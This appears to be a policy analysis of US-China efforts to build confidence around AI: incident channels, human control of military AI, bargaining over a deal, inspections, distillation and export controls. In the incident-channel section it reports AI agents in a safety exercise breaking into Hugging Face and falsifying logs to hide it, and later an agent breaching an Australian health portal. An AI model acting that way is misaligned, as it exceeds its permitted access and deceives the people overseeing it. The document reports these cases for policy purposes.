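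War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes such access as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without verification or enforcement. The Cold War precedent is encouraging, but progress was slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, but they didn't agree on permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk until 1987. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

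The November agreement is less solid. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but the account doesn't mention armed forces.

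In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that both governments put it in their official accounts. Each could therefore later quote the other's words.

The military promise would be hard to check even if it were put in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which actions count as major. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within two seconds would arguably be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. The promise also would not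 protect anyone from a coup, because a president with sole command of a robot army would be a human involved in all its decisions.

Trump's remarks on regulating AI have varied. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, though at the summit itself he had opposed any "globalist" rules. None of these remarks suggests he would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and Xi has not publicly offered to open Chinese ones.

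### Governments that can't see into their own companies

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a warning between the two countries would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either one. During a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

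No federal law in the United States requires companies to report AI safety problems, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A White House agreement commits AI companies to finding and fixing such problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting them and doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator. China's government has far more authority over its companies but spreads it across several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

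Each government would struggle to give the other a full account even if it wanted to. An incident channel would probably benefit each government's own officials first, because companies would have to report to them. Legislators could require that each report also go to their own committees and to an independent body, so that the president is not the only one informed.

### What each side would want from a deal

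Friedman argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a deal both sides would accept. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

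A simple calculation shows how much room there might be between the two. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing. Both governments give the United States an 80 per cent chance of winning, unless a disaster ruins both countries first, and they put the risk of disaster at 20 per cent. On average, racing is then worth

0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 to the United States, and 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 to China.

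A deal that removed the risk would let Washington and Beijing divide the whole 100. Both would be better off if the American share were between 64 and 84. This 20-point range comes entirely from avoiding the disaster. An equal split lies outside it, and Washington would accept one only if it put the risk of disaster above 37.5 per cent. Beijing would reject a 90–10 split in Washington's favour.

The two governments may not agree on the odds. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Beijing put its own chance at 50 per cent instead of 20, it would want at least 40. Washington would still want 64, and those demands add up to more than the 100 available.

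Inspection could narrow such a disagreement. If a count of chips persuaded Beijing that its chance was only 30 per cent, it would settle for 24, and a deal would be possible again. But a government that expected the count to weaken its bargaining position might refuse it, as Britain did between the wars when it refused inspections that would have exposed its weakness.

The leader would demand a still larger share if the deal might not last. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose it collapses before either side has gained much, and shared research has by then raised China's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent. A renewed race would then be worth only 48 points to the United States. To offset that risk, Washington would want about 79 of the 100 points for as long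 as the deal held, up from 64.

Publishing algorithms is a bigger concession for Washington than sharing a chip count or a proof that a data centre ran only approved models, because published algorithms make China better at building AI and Washington can't take them back. Friedman's objection is therefore much stronger against Plan A's duty to publish research than against its checks on compute, and a leading state could accept the checks while refusing to publish. Beijing would then gain less from the deal, so it might ask for something else in return, such as looser export controls. Friedman includes conditional relief of that kind among the modest steps worth trying. Washington could stop chip sales if China broke the terms, although China would keep the chips already delivered.

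### Whether a leader might still want a deal

The calculation assumes that a government is indifferent to risk. Under its odds, the United States has a 64 per cent chance of getting everything and a 36 per cent chance of getting nothing, because it either loses or shares in the disaster. A government that dreaded getting nothing might prefer a guaranteed 50 per cent share to a gamble worth 64 per cent on average.

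There is some evidence that Washington fears being overtaken. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A state with that fear has reason to want to see its rival's projects, and Bessent defended the incident channel as a move towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. In May he had said that the United States could hold talks because it was in the lead (CNBC, 2026, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*). So a lead may make talks easier to defend at home, even though it reduces what the leader needs from them.

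Bessent himself draws the opposite conclusion from the danger. He says the United States must stay ahead because its own laboratories are the best defence against Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Fear of losing a race can lead a government to insure itself against losing or to speed up, and so far Washington has mostly sped up.

Fear of losing control of AI is a better reason for a deal, because developing AI faster doesn't help a country keep control of it. The UK's AI Security Institute told the British prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it was highly uncertain about the pace. But Trump calls AI "almost completely good". If Washington put the risk of disaster at 5 per cent instead of 20, a deal would have to be worth at least 76 points to it instead of 64. Convincing evidence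 about that risk might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than better inspection equipment would.

China's leaders might understand the risk and still refuse. Plan A expects the Communist Party to change its position once it appreciates what superintelligence could do. Friedman doubts this, because the Party also wants technological self-reliance and control at home. The Party might prefer weaker AI that it owns outright to stronger AI that exposes its research to foreigners. If so, part of what Beijing wants is not a share of the benefits of AI, and offering it a larger share wouldn't persuade it to accept inspectors.

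Each country would also find different parts of a deal hard to deliver. Friedman thinks Beijing could direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but would be poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about sites linked to its armed forces. Washington has stronger courts and more independent experts, but private companies own the country's data centres, the Senate must consent to formal treaties, and a new president may dislike an agreement the previous one signed.

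### Distillation, export controls and back doors

The two governments already accuse each other of abusing the access they have. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese company can distill a model through an ordinary customer account, without stealing weights or code. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that distillation was one of the issues blocking cooperation.

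This dispute matters for the design of inspections because the archive that a network tap requires would be excellent material for distillation. A verifier that received only hashes would get none of that material. Tests of a rival's model are riskier, because the tester normally reads the answers. The two sides could run the questions inside a sealed facility and release only the scores, or limit the number of answers that leave.

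In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that companies have already published in papers or open-source releases. Beijing might treat showing unpublished code to a foreign auditor as an export, so a treaty would need to say that inspection doesn't count as one.

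Washington has also been tightening its rules. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The United States would have to reverse this policy to join Plan A, because the plan's research sites would rent computing time to outsiders, including Chinese ones.

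China's suspicion of American hardware goes back further. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The location checks and hardware locks that arms controllers want are similar to these features, so Beijing is unlikely to accept them if an American company designs them alone. This favours equipment that each side builds for itself and the other can check, such as the optical splitters in Cankaya's design.

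The suspicion may also make chip sales a less useful source of information. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. The more chips China makes itself, the less Washington can learn from Nvidia's sales records, and the more Washington needs Beijing's consent to count China's chips.

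### Countries outside the talks

The most ambitious proposal from a third government is Britain's. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. In outline, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives it four parts:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
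- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The outline requires developers to disclose information, but it doesn't require states to tell one another how many chips they have or what their armed forces are building, so it wouldn't verify a limit on AI. It would help with the earlier problem that governments lack reports from their own companies, and including the public and independent experts would keep the information from staying with one ministry. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but Trump has dismissed international guardrails. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

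Other countries have reasons to want more than a private channel between Washington and Beijing. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and warnings shared only between those two governments would not have helped Australian patients. Countries in Australia's position would benefit from a shared reporting system even if they never built a frontier model.

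Friedman says a deal would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, among others, and expects each to bargain for technology, exemptions or security guarantees. Taiwan has the most at stake, because inspectors would need to enter its chip factories and Beijing claims the island as its own. At Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan in the same meeting as AI, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Taiwan's government could reasonably fear that the two powers would settle its status as part of a larger deal, and it might demand a guarantee before admitting inspectors. Its leverage would be greatest at the start, when nobody could count new chips without its cooperation.

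### Steps that could come first

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends 23 measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. One is for the United States to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Others call for American agencies and companies to build prototypes, test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, and to offer prizes for solving verification problems. It also recommends raising the budget of the American government's AI testing centre to at least $84 million a year. The Associated Press puts the centre's current budget at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of what the British institute receives.

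IFP also wants Washington to extend its lead, partly through tighter controls on chip-making equipment, to gain time and leverage. In the numerical example, raising the American chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent would keep the range of possible deals 20 points wide but shift it in Washington's favour. That works only if Beijing accepts that it has fallen further behind. If the controls instead convince Beijing that the talks are a form of containment, Washington could lose the cooperation that IFP hopes to prepare.

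Several early steps would cost either side very little, judging by what each would reveal to the rival.

| Step | What the rival would learn |
|---|---|
| Agree what counts as a serious incident | Nothing about any model or site |
| Build a verifiable data centre at home and test it | How the equipment works, which both sides need to know anyway |
| Exchange methods for testing models | What the other side knows how to look for |
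| Warn each other of incidents | That something failed, and perhaps the weakness that caused it |
| Run the same tests for a few catastrophic abilities | Scores, and possibly answers |
| Visit declared civilian data centres | Chip numbers, layout and security |

The first two reveal nothing sensitive, and neither government needs the other's permission to begin the second. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging those practices is nearly as safe if they leave out the questions about weapons. An incident report is more sensitive, because identifying the flaw that let an agent escape would show the other side's hackers where to look. The sender could report the harm at once and describe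 the flaw after fixing it.

Visits and shared tests should come later. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and concessions that either side can reverse, and include notice periods for withdrawal. For example, governments could try inspections at a few civilian sites and stop if the inspectors turned out to be spying.

The two countries could also rehearse the full checking procedure on an open-weight model, where a leak would do no harm. Each side could spend the trial trying to smuggle data past the other, and both would learn the normal error rates that Cankaya wants states to measure in advance. But a government might save its best attack for the real system. Prizes for independent hackers would help, because hackers get paid only for the attacks they reveal.
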